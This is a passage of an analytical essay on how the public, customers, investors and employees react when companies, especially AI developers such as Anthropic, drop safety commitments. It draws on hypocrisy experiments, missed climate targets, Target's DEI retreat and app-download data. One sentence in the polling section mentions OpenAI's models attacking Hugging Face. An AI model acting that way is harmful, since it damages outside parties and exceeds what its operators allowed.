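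In the first experiment, 88 Americans and 65 Indians judged a misdeed, then judged it again after learning that the culprit had preached against it. This design separates the reaction to the preaching from the reaction to the misdeed. Across three experiments, the preaching increased condemnation less in India, Indonesia and Japan than in the United States. In a separate survey of employees from 46 countries, people trusted managers less if the managers' words and deeds often conflicted, but the link was weaker in more interdependent cultures. The survey shows that the pattern extends beyond invented stories, but it can't establish cause, since employees who already distrust a manager may notice more inconsistencies.

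Dong et al. (2021) found that people judged competent hypocrites more harshly than less competent ones, because they saw the gap between words and deeds as intentional and self-interested. This happened even when the competence was in an unrelated field. A leading AI company might therefore struggle to persuade people that it had broken a promise by accident.

People are more willing to accuse their enemies of hypocrisy and to defend their allies against the charge, according to London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (2024). Critics and supporters of a developer may therefore disagree about whether it was hypocritical even when they agree on what it did.

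### Promising first, and changing one's mind

O'Connor and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the same statement and conflicting act seemed more hypocritical when the statement came first. When the act came first, people thought the speaker had changed for the better.

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz similarly found in 2009 that consumers saw more hypocrisy when a company announced a standard of social responsibility before contradicting it than when it announced the standard afterwards. An AI developer that releases a model carelessly and then adopts a safety framework might therefore attract less anger than one that adopts the framework first, even though both made one promise and one careless release. This gives companies a reason to delay a promise until they have finished doing what it would forbid.

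AI developers tend to revise a promise before breaking it, so experiments on leaders who openly change their minds fit their behaviour more closely. In 15 studies with more than 5,500 participants, Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) compared leaders who had first defended a position on moral grounds with leaders who had defended it on practical grounds. When the leaders changed their minds, participants judged those who had argued on moral grounds to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support. Even participants who agreed with the new position judged them this way.

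That last result helps to explain how Habryka can think Anthropic was right to drop its old policy and still want it to answer for doing so. It also suggests that announcing a safety rule as a moral duty is riskier than announcing it as sensible engineering. If a developer says it tests models because untested products annoy customers, people may forgive it for changing the tests, but it would get less credit for its principles in the meantime.

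People judged moral leaders more courageous, but no less hypocritical, when the leaders attributed a change of position to a transformative personal experience. A company that describes what it has learned from applying its policy might therefore gain some respect but still seem hypocritical.

### Why organisations promise in absolute terms

Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) found in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* that people penalise those who admit that a moral rule has exceptions, sometimes more than they penalise hypocrites. This gives organisations a reason not to make modest promises with many exceptions, even if they want to avoid the damage of breaking a promise.

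In the first study, 1,021 Americans recruited online read about a fictional politician who lied about the source of his campaign money. Beforehand, some had read an interview in which he said it is never okay for a politician to lie, while others had read one in which he said it is sometimes okay. The second group thought him less hypocritical but also less moral, and they were less willing to vote for him. Their willingness averaged 2.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.01 in the first group.

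The second study, with 564 participants, added a politician who took no position on lying. It also measured opinions before and after the lie came out, again on seven-point scales.

| What the politician said about lying | Morality before the lie | Morality after the lie | Hypocrisy after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is never okay | 4.92 | 2.79 | 5.66 |
| Nothing | 4.65 | 2.94 | 5.24 |
| It is sometimes okay | 2.54 | 1.96 | 4.97 |

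The hypocrite's morality rating fell the most, by 2.13 points, but the politician who admitted to exceptions started so low that his final rating was still the lowest. Huppert and colleagues think he was rated lower because people treat an absolute stance as a sign of future honesty, even after the speaker has lied. Their statistical analysis supports this explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the ratings because they measured participants' expectations rather than changing them experimentally.

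The hypocrite did no worse than the politician who had said nothing, which seems to conflict with the large hypocrisy penalty in the music-downloading study. One possible reason is that people assume all politicians claim to be honest, so even a silent one seems to have broken a promise. Participants did see the silent politician as fairly hypocritical. If the public similarly assumes that every AI company promises to be safe, a developer may gain little protection by keeping quiet.

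The absolute stance also gave the politician no lasting advantage over silence. Before the lie, participants expected him to be more honest in future than the silent politician (5.18 against 4.52), but afterwards both scored 2.88. An organisation can still benefit from such a stance until someone discovers the breach, like the company in the earlier pause example.

People who have to take a position seem to understand these incentives. In a small survey at a university laboratory, 10% of participants privately believed that lying is never okay, but 29% said they would take that position in public to win trust. Huppert, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that local government officials also expected voters to trust a hypocrite more than someone who admitted to flexible views and then lied.

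A developer choosing between "we will not release a dangerous model" and "we will not release one unless a rival does" is in a similar position. The second promise may describe its intentions more accurately, but the first will probably sound more principled. One important difference is that a developer can defend its exception as a way to make the world safer, whereas the politician in these studies gave no reason for his.

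In the later studies, people penalised saying that lying is "rarely" okay less than saying it is "sometimes" okay. A promise with one narrow exception might therefore keep much of the appeal of an absolute promise while giving the company some flexibility. Anthropic's original exception, for an extreme emergency, was narrow in this way, but the wider one that replaced it was closer to "sometimes".

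### Dislike of profit

People can also object to profit when nobody has promised anything. In seven studies that Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron reported in 2017, Americans tended to see profit as conflicting with the good of society. Participants expected an invented organisation to do more harm if it was described as "for-profit" instead of "non-profit". They also thought that a company could raise its long-run profits by doing more harm. Asking them to think carefully about long-run incentives weakened this belief, which suggests that some of the distrust comes from overlooking how a company can profit by treating people well.

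Distrust of profit is sometimes justified, as the nursing home study showed. But people who assume the worst about any profitable company may accuse a developer of greed when it made a decision for other reasons.

People can judge someone who benefits from doing good more harshly than someone who benefits without doing any good. In 2014 Newman and Cain told participants about a man who wanted to win a woman's affection by helping out where she worked. Participants thought less of him if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop, even though only his work at the shelter helped homeless people. Newman and Cain's explanation is that charity makes people think of someone who would have helped without wanting anything in return, while an ordinary selfish act doesn't.

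People may compare a developer that has a safety mission to a charity, but compare an openly commercial one to other businesses. They could then criticise the developer with the safety mission more for making money, even if it did more good and kept every promise.

### Separating hypocrisy from profit

An experimenter has to vary both causes in the same study to find out how much each contributes. Suppose participants read about an AI company that releases a model without a particular safety test. The versions differ in whether the company had publicly promised to run the test, and in whether it skips the test to win a profitable contract or for a reason that earns it nothing, such as sparing a manager the embarrassment of a delay. Each participant reads one of the four versions, which all describe the same model, missing test and danger.

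The table shows what average condemnation might be, on a scale from 0 to 100, if each explanation were true. All the ratings are invented.

| Explanation | No promise, other reason | Promise, other reason | No promise, profit | Promise, profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only hypocrisy matters | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Only profit matters | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Both matter, and their effects add up | 30 | 45 | 50 | 65 |
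| Both matter, and each makes the other worse | 30 | 45 | 50 | 75 |

The last column looks much the same under every explanation. Most real disputes about AI companies fall into that column, so we can learn little about the cause of public anger from its strength.

In the last row, the promise adds 15 points when no money is involved, and profit adds 20 when there was no promise. If these effects simply added up, condemnation would be 65, but it is 75. The extra 10 points come from the combination of promise and profit. People might, for example, take the profit as proof that the promise was never sincere. Dong et al. found that apparent self-interest makes hypocrisy look worse, which is a reason to expect such an effect.

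Detecting the extra 10 points would take a much larger study than detecting the average effect of the promise, which is 20 points in the last row. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 13 people per version would usually be enough to detect the average effect. Detecting the extra 10 points equally reliably would take nearly 200 people per version, or almost 800 in all. Researchers running a small study could easily conclude that the effects of the two causes add up when they don't.

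The experimenter would also have to check what participants assumed. Some would suspect a profit motive whatever the story said, and some would imagine a promise the company had not made, as people may have done with the silent politician. Either assumption would make the versions of the story seem more alike and hide a real effect. The experimenter could ask participants afterwards what the company had promised and why they thought it had acted as it did, to see how common these assumptions were.

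A fifth version is worth adding, in which the company keeps its promise and still makes a profit. Newman and Cain's results suggest that people might dislike this company too. If they did, some of the anger at a company that breaks its promise for money would be a reaction to its combining a mission with profit, and the company would have faced that anger even if it had kept its promise.

None of the experiments described here involved an AI developer. Huppert and colleagues came closest to the two-by-two design by testing absolute and flexible stances with both selfish and well-meant lies. People preferred the absolute stance whichever kind of lie followed. But the study mainly compared two kinds of statement, and the lies were told by individuals in small economic games. The existing evidence shows that hypocrisy and profit can each provoke disapproval, but not which matters more when a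 company abandons a safety promise.

### From a short story to a real company

In most of these experiments, participants learn within a few minutes what someone said and what they then did. Anthropic removed its pause commitment more than two years after making it, and many people probably heard about only one of those events. Those who heard about both also heard the company's reasons and its critics' replies. Noticing the mismatch is the first step in Effron and colleagues' two-step account, and a short story makes that step almost automatic, so experiments probably exaggerate how often a broken promise causes anger.

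The wrongs in these experiments are also small, such as a lie in a game or an illegal download, so condemnation ratings have plenty of room to rise when the culprit is a hypocrite. If a company's carelessness killed people, participants might rate it near the top of the scale whether or not it had promised to be careful. The measured hypocrisy penalty would then be smaller, even if participants cared just as much about the broken promise.

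Most participants were Americans who answer online surveys for small payments, and some read carelessly. Huppert and colleagues excluded 184 people from their first study for failing questions about the story, and various checks removed a quarter of the sample from the comparison of Americans and Indians. Removing these people makes the results more reliable, but those who remain read more attentively than most people read the news. The cultural differences are also a reason not to assume that customers in Tokyo or Jakarta would react as Americans do.

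It is also uncertain how far findings about individuals apply to companies. Effron and colleagues argue in their review that people often treat organisations as if they had minds, and react to their inconsistencies much as they react to a person's. The consumer experiments by Wagner, Lutz and Weitz support this for the effect of whether words or deeds come first. But the people who break a company's promise may not be the ones who made it, and audiences might excuse a new chief executive for breaking a predecessor's promise when they wouldn't excuse an individual for breaking their own. People also expect companies to seek profit, so they may be less shocked when one does.

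Participants also lose nothing by giving a rating. Some studies measured trust in games played for money, but the sums were small. Outside these studies, a customer who acts on their objection to a developer's broken promise has to find another model and move their work to it, and an employee who does so may have to give up shares.

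## How customers, markets and the public react when principles are dropped

Share prices, shop visits and app downloads can show whether people punish real companies for breaking promises as they punish fictional ones. But nobody varied the broken promise while holding everything else fixed, so any change in these measures has several possible explanations.

### Good reputations and bad news

When something goes wrong at a company with a good reputation, people may give it the benefit of the doubt, or they may be more disappointed because they expected more. *Well Known or Well Liked?* gives examples of each. Tesla's shares fell by about 30% after a video showed one of its cars on fire, then reached new highs within months. Volkswagen ran into serious trouble despite its good reputation.

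*The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) tested the two possibilities on product recalls in the American car industry between 1975 and 1999. Carmakers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty when they recalled cars. The penalty was smaller for carmakers that specialised, and for those with few equally reputable rivals, presumably because disappointed buyers had nowhere better to go. Having few such rivals might also protect Anthropic, because someone who chose Claude for the company's safety record and then felt let down might not believe that any rival was safer.

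The carmakers disappointed people who expected quality, but most had probably not chosen to let it slip, so a faulty car is not the same as a dropped principle.

Janney and Gove (2011), in *Reputation and corporate social responsibility aberrations, trends, and hypocrisy*, examined hypocrisy more directly by studying companies that had backdated stock options. An option usually lets an executive buy shares at the price on the day the company grants it. If the price was $20 a month ago and is $30 today, a company that pretends it granted the option a month ago gives the executive an immediate gain of $10 a share and hides it from shareholders.

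Janney and Gove examined how the stock market reacted when companies' involvement in stock option backdating came to light. Share prices fell less at companies with a general reputation for social responsibility, but more at those with a reputation for good governance. Backdating is a failure of governance, so it contradicted that reputation. *CEO hypocrisy* similarly hypothesises that the public condemns excessive executive pay more when the company has a good reputation in the same moral field. If this pattern holds for AI, a developer's gifts to charity might soften the reaction to a safety failure, while its claims about safety would make it worse.

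However, share prices can't show that anyone was angry. Suppose investors will pay 5% more for a company they believe is well governed. News of backdating would remove that 5%, on top of the loss that a company with an ordinary reputation would suffer. The extra fall would look like a hypocrisy penalty even if investors were only correcting a mistake about the company's value.

The penalty may also depend on what other companies are doing. Carmakers tend to announce recalls in clusters, and those that follow the first one lose up to 67% less on the stock market, according to Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together*. AI developers that weaken their safety frameworks at about the same time might benefit similarly. But Anthropic was hurt even though it didn't go first, since Google DeepMind had already made some of its safeguards conditional on what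 rivals did.

### Promises that disappear

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) is the largest study of what happens after companies miss their public targets. It followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It counted a target as "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before achieving it and never disclosed the outcome.

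| Outcome | Companies | Companies that issued a press release about the outcome | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its climate target for that year, and the airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

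Some companies dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one, so a disappearance is not always a retreat. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome for companies that had dropped a promise to cut their total emissions by a fixed amount, and 63% of those would have missed it. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 200 would have missed. Adding them to the 88 open failures would raise the failure rate from 8% of the sample to 28%. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

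Jiang and colleagues then looked for a penalty by comparing companies that missed their targets with those that met them. They examined share prices over three days, trading volume, shareholders' environmental proposals, the tone of media coverage and environmental ratings. They found no significant penalty on any of these measures, except that one rating agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed an easy target. With only 88 failures in the sample, they could have missed a small penalty. Companies had received better ratings and warmer coverage when they announced the targets, but faced little or no penalty for missing them.

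A company can quietly drop a promise without being punished, because people object only if somebody remembers the promise, finds out what became of it and tells others. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that failed to keep their promises, and only 26 of these reports admitted the failure. The media covered only three of the companies that failed, all among the 26, or about 12% of those that admitted it.

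Two of the three, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, had their failure reported in a headline. From the day before the article to ten days after it, their shares fell by 4.2% and 5.8% relative to what would normally be expected. Both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are far too few to show that the articles caused the falls. But if a headline did cost a company 5% of its value, a company that admitted its failure would have an expected loss of 0.6% (a 12% chance of losing 5%), while one that stayed silent would expect to lose nothing. Companies would then lose value for admitting a failure as much as for the failure itself.

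Stricter disclosure rules don't necessarily keep targets from disappearing. Targets disappeared more often in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information, perhaps because companies under more pressure would rather drop a target than be seen to miss it. They disappeared less often in countries with a freer press, and at companies whose emissions attracted more media attention. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that companies are more likely to keep their targets when outsiders are watching.

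Bloggers, researchers and rival developers compare versions of AI safety frameworks, so it is hard to delete a promise without anyone noticing. Failing to keep a promise is easier to hide, as OpenAI's unmet pledge of computing power showed.

### Target's retreat from its diversity programme

Target, an American department store chain, had prominently supported racial justice for several years when it announced on 24 January 2025 that it was cutting back its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programme. The cutback is a useful test of how customers react because shoppers could see the change and could shop elsewhere, although the programme was not a safety commitment.

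Placer.ai, which estimates how many people visit shops, found that visits to Target in the week after it backtracked on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) were 4% lower than a year earlier. They were down 8.6% the next week and 3.9% the week after that, according to Retail Brew's *Foot traffic fell at Target after it backtracked on DEI* (2025). Black clergy then organised a boycott of more than 40 days, and over 150,000 people signed up.

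Walmart and McDonald's also cut back their diversity programmes, while Costco kept its own, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows the change in visits from the same month a year earlier, as Fortune (2025) reported in April and again in September.

| Chain | Diversity programme | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Cut back | −6.5% | −3.3% |
| Walmart | Cut back | −3.8% | −0.6% |
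| McDonald's | Cut back | −1% | Not reported |
| Costco | Kept | +7.5% | +5.2% |

Comparing chains removes influences that affected them all, such as the date of Easter, which fell in March in 2024 but in April in 2025 and so made March 2025 look worse for most shops. In both March and August, Target did 2.7 percentage points worse than Walmart. If Target would otherwise have changed in line with Walmart, 2.7 points is the extra loss to explain. The gap between Target and Costco was much larger, at 14 points in March and 8.5 in August, but attributing all of it to Costco's diversity policy would ignore Costco's other advantages.

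Retail Brew (2025) suggested that the backlash against Target stood out because the company had championed racial and social justice. If so, customers were punishing hypocrisy, which would match the finding that carmakers with better reputations lose more from a recall. But Target's support for the cause had probably attracted customers who cared about it, and they might have objected just as strongly to a shop that had never supported diversity and then came out against it. The data on visits can't show whether customers were angry about the inconsistency or the new position.

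Target also had problems unrelated to diversity. In November 2024 it reported one of its biggest earnings misses in years, and its shares fell by more than 20%, according to Quartz. Consumer confidence dropped sharply in February 2025, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Target's foot traffic down amid economic uncertainty, DEI boycotts* (2025) noted. EMARKETER pointed to a wider decline in spending on things people can put off buying. A chain that sells a lot of clothes and furnishings would suffer more from this than one that mainly sells food. However, visits to Target had not fallen in January before the announcement, which is some evidence that the announcement contributed to the later decline.

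Target probably lost a smaller share of its business than of its shop visits. It reported that transactions in its shops and online fell by 2.4% in the first quarter, according to Fortune, while visits to its shops had been down by around 6% in a typical week. Brian Cornell, its chief executive, blamed several causes, including consumer confidence, tariffs and the reaction to the January announcement.

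### ChatGPT and Claude after the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on Tuesday 24 February 2026. On Thursday it refused to lift its two limits on military use of Claude. On Friday OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates of what app users did next. Lee works for Sensor Tower, which tracks apps. The table shows changes in the United States from the previous day.

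| Measure | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% |
| Claude revenue from subscriptions in the app | +28% | +25% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Not reported | +295% |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not reported | −13% |

Over the two days, Claude's downloads doubled and its in-app subscription revenue rose by 60%. Nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, and from then until 3 March daily deletions averaged about three times the previous month's level. On 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

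Some of these figures exaggerate the damage to OpenAI. People may use ChatGPT less at weekends, which would account for part of Saturday's 13% fall in daily users. Lee also reports that ChatGPT's daily users were only 2% below the previous week's level. The shift was large for Anthropic's app, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so even a 10% increase in Claude's users would equal less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's.

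Claude's downloads jumped on Friday, while ChatGPT's were still rising, so the first wave of new users was probably responding to Anthropic's refusal and the publicity around it. The ChatGPT uninstalls came on Saturday, as news of OpenAI's deal spread, and seem to have been a separate reaction to that deal.

Any reaction to the end of the pause commitment is much harder to detect. Lee gives no daily figures for the Tuesday and Wednesday, before the refusal. Claude rose more than 20 places in Apple's American app rankings between 22 and 28 February, so dropping the commitment did not stop it gaining users. But if some customers left on the Wednesday, Friday's surge would have hidden their departure. Claude was also climbing before either event. It ranked 124th on 28 January and must have been in the twenties by 22 February.

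These results suggest that customers don't consistently punish companies for dropping their principles. Anthropic gained customers in the week it gave up its best-known safety promise. Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons a year earlier and also had a Pentagon contract, yet American downloads of its Gemini app rose by 9% during the same two days. The most likely explanation is that most customers responded to what was in the news. A company's refusal to help with mass surveillance is an easy story to follow, while the pause commitment was part of a long policy document that few customers had read.

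Political sympathy is another possible explanation. Americans who disliked the Trump administration had a reason to support a company it was threatening, whatever that company had promised. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes praise for Anthropic from Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, so approval was not confined to the left. But one policy expert's praise is weak evidence of why hundreds of thousands of people might download an app, and Lee's data don't include users' politics.

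*Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the surge shows Anthropic's mission and commercial interests are better aligned than critics had assumed. That may be true of the two military limits, which customers heard about, agreed with and could support by installing a free app. The pause commitment was meant to prevent much larger disasters, but there is no sign that keeping it would have attracted subscribers.

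The new users may not have stayed, either. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people and found that users commonly kept two or three AI assistants and chose between them by task, so someone who installed Claude may have kept using ChatGPT. Someone who deletes the ChatGPT app can still use the website and may still be paying for a subscription. Lee's figures end on 3 March, so they cover only a few days of protest and cannot show whether users switched permanently.

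### Four causes that fit the same behaviour

Shoppers and app users had several reasons to act as they did, and each reason predicts much the same figures.

| Possible cause | Target's lost visits | The move from ChatGPT to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Hypocrisy | Target had championed a cause that it then backed away from | OpenAI had presented itself as working for all humanity |
| Greed | Target protected its business from political trouble | OpenAI took work that a rival had put at risk on principle |
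| Partisanship | Liberal shoppers disliked a concession to the administration | The administration's opponents backed the company it was threatening |
| Product or economy | Shoppers were cutting back on things they could do without | Claude was already gaining users and had made it easier to import a user's history from other assistants |

Greed is the hardest to isolate because neither company clearly dropped a principle to make more money. Target was under political and legal pressure, and OpenAI could argue that it was helping its country's armed forces. There is also no good comparison company that made the same profitable decision without having claimed any principles. Walmart comes closest, but its customers differ from Target's in politics, income and what they buy.

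The causes can also reinforce each other. The experiments found that partisans are quicker to see hypocrisy in their opponents, so political anger may lead to the accusation of hypocrisy rather than being a separate reason for leaving. A customer who was already thinking of trying another assistant may also switch when a scandal breaks. Asking people why they left would help only a little to tell these causes apart, because leaving on principle is a more flattering explanation than preferring another app.

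### What people tell pollsters

The business research organisation Just Capital surveyed 1,000 American adults online on 18 August 2026, a month after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and on the day OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training. According to *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (Just Capital, 2026), 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that developers could evaluate each new model more carefully, and half of those supporters did so strongly. Support was 78% among people who use AI every day.

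Respondents said a pause would also increase trust, though not by much. The table shows the share who said it would make them trust AI more.

| Group | Would trust AI models more | Would trust AI companies more |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 55% | 51% |
| People who use AI every day | 72% | 54% |
| People who oppose a pause | 21% | 31% |

Only 18% of all adults said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies "a lot". Of those who said a pause would make no difference, 43% said this was because they would still distrust AI. A developer that pauses to win over sceptics may therefore fail to persuade many of them.

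The question was easy to agree with. It combined pausing with the much milder step of slowing down, and mentioned a benefit but no cost. It did not specify how long a pause would last or whether rivals would pause too, which was the central issue in the argument over Anthropic's commitment. When the survey raised possible costs separately, 40% said that losing American technological or military dominance would be a major problem, and 33% said the same about more competition from Chinese models. Some people must have both supported a pause and worried about its effects, and we can't tell from their answers which they would choose if they had to. The respondents were also not a random sample, so Just Capital could not calculate a margin of error.

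*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) summarises three other polls that found a similar lack of confidence. Gallup found that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, and that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after rising for two years. Most Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI is advancing too fast. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than three-quarters said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, even though more people are using it.

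None of these questions is about whether AI companies keep their promises. Someone may distrust AI because it gives wrong answers or threatens their job, without having any opinion about broken commitments. The closest evidence is Just Capital's question about who should monitor AI safety. The most popular answer was a federal agency, with 23%, while 18% of all respondents and 29% of daily users chose a coalition of technology companies. The low overall figure for the coalition suggests that few people want to rely on the industry's word, but 20% weren't sure, and no answer came close to a majority.

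Low public trust could weaken the penalty for hypocrisy. If most people never believed that developers would put safety first, a broken promise would only confirm what they thought. Developers would then have little trust to lose, and so less reason to keep a promise when it became expensive.

### Employees, business customers and investors

The people who know most about safety commitments are few, but they influence a developer more than the general public does. Gioino argues that Anthropic's warnings about AI reassured engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, who saw them as a sign of diligence, while the wider public heard only that AI was dangerous. If she is right, a developer's reputation for safety has value mainly among specialists, and their reaction to a dropped commitment matters most.

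A business customer can also do more damage by leaving than an individual subscriber can. If a developer had a million subscribers paying $20 a month and 5% of them left, it would lose $12 million a year. Losing one large corporate customer could cost it as much. But companies choose a model mainly for its price, quality and reliability, and they take longer to switch.

Employees are even harder to replace. Outside AI, Coca-Cola has warned that challenges to diversity policies could limit its growth by making it difficult to attract or keep staff, according to EMARKETER. At an AI developer, a few dozen researchers may do work that hardly anyone else can, and some turned down other careers because they believed in its safety promises. But employees' influence doesn't always favour safety. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board.

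Investors may even welcome the end of a costly commitment. Dropping a promise to pause, for example, could raise a developer's value by removing a threat to future revenue, provided that customers and regulators don't object. Anthropic's shares rose above their offering price nine months after it gave up its pause commitment, but too much else had changed by then for the rise to show what investors thought of the decision. The falls in share prices after the backdating scandal are a poor guide, because backdating took money from shareholders, whereas dropping a safety promise may make them money while putting other people at risk.

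Specialists also affect whether anyone else hears about a dropped promise. Journalists rarely checked corporate climate targets, and reported failures only when the company had admitted them. AI developers face researchers who read each new version of a safety framework and former employees who know what happened inside the company. The public's reaction then depends on whether those people can explain a change in a technical document in a way that customers understand.
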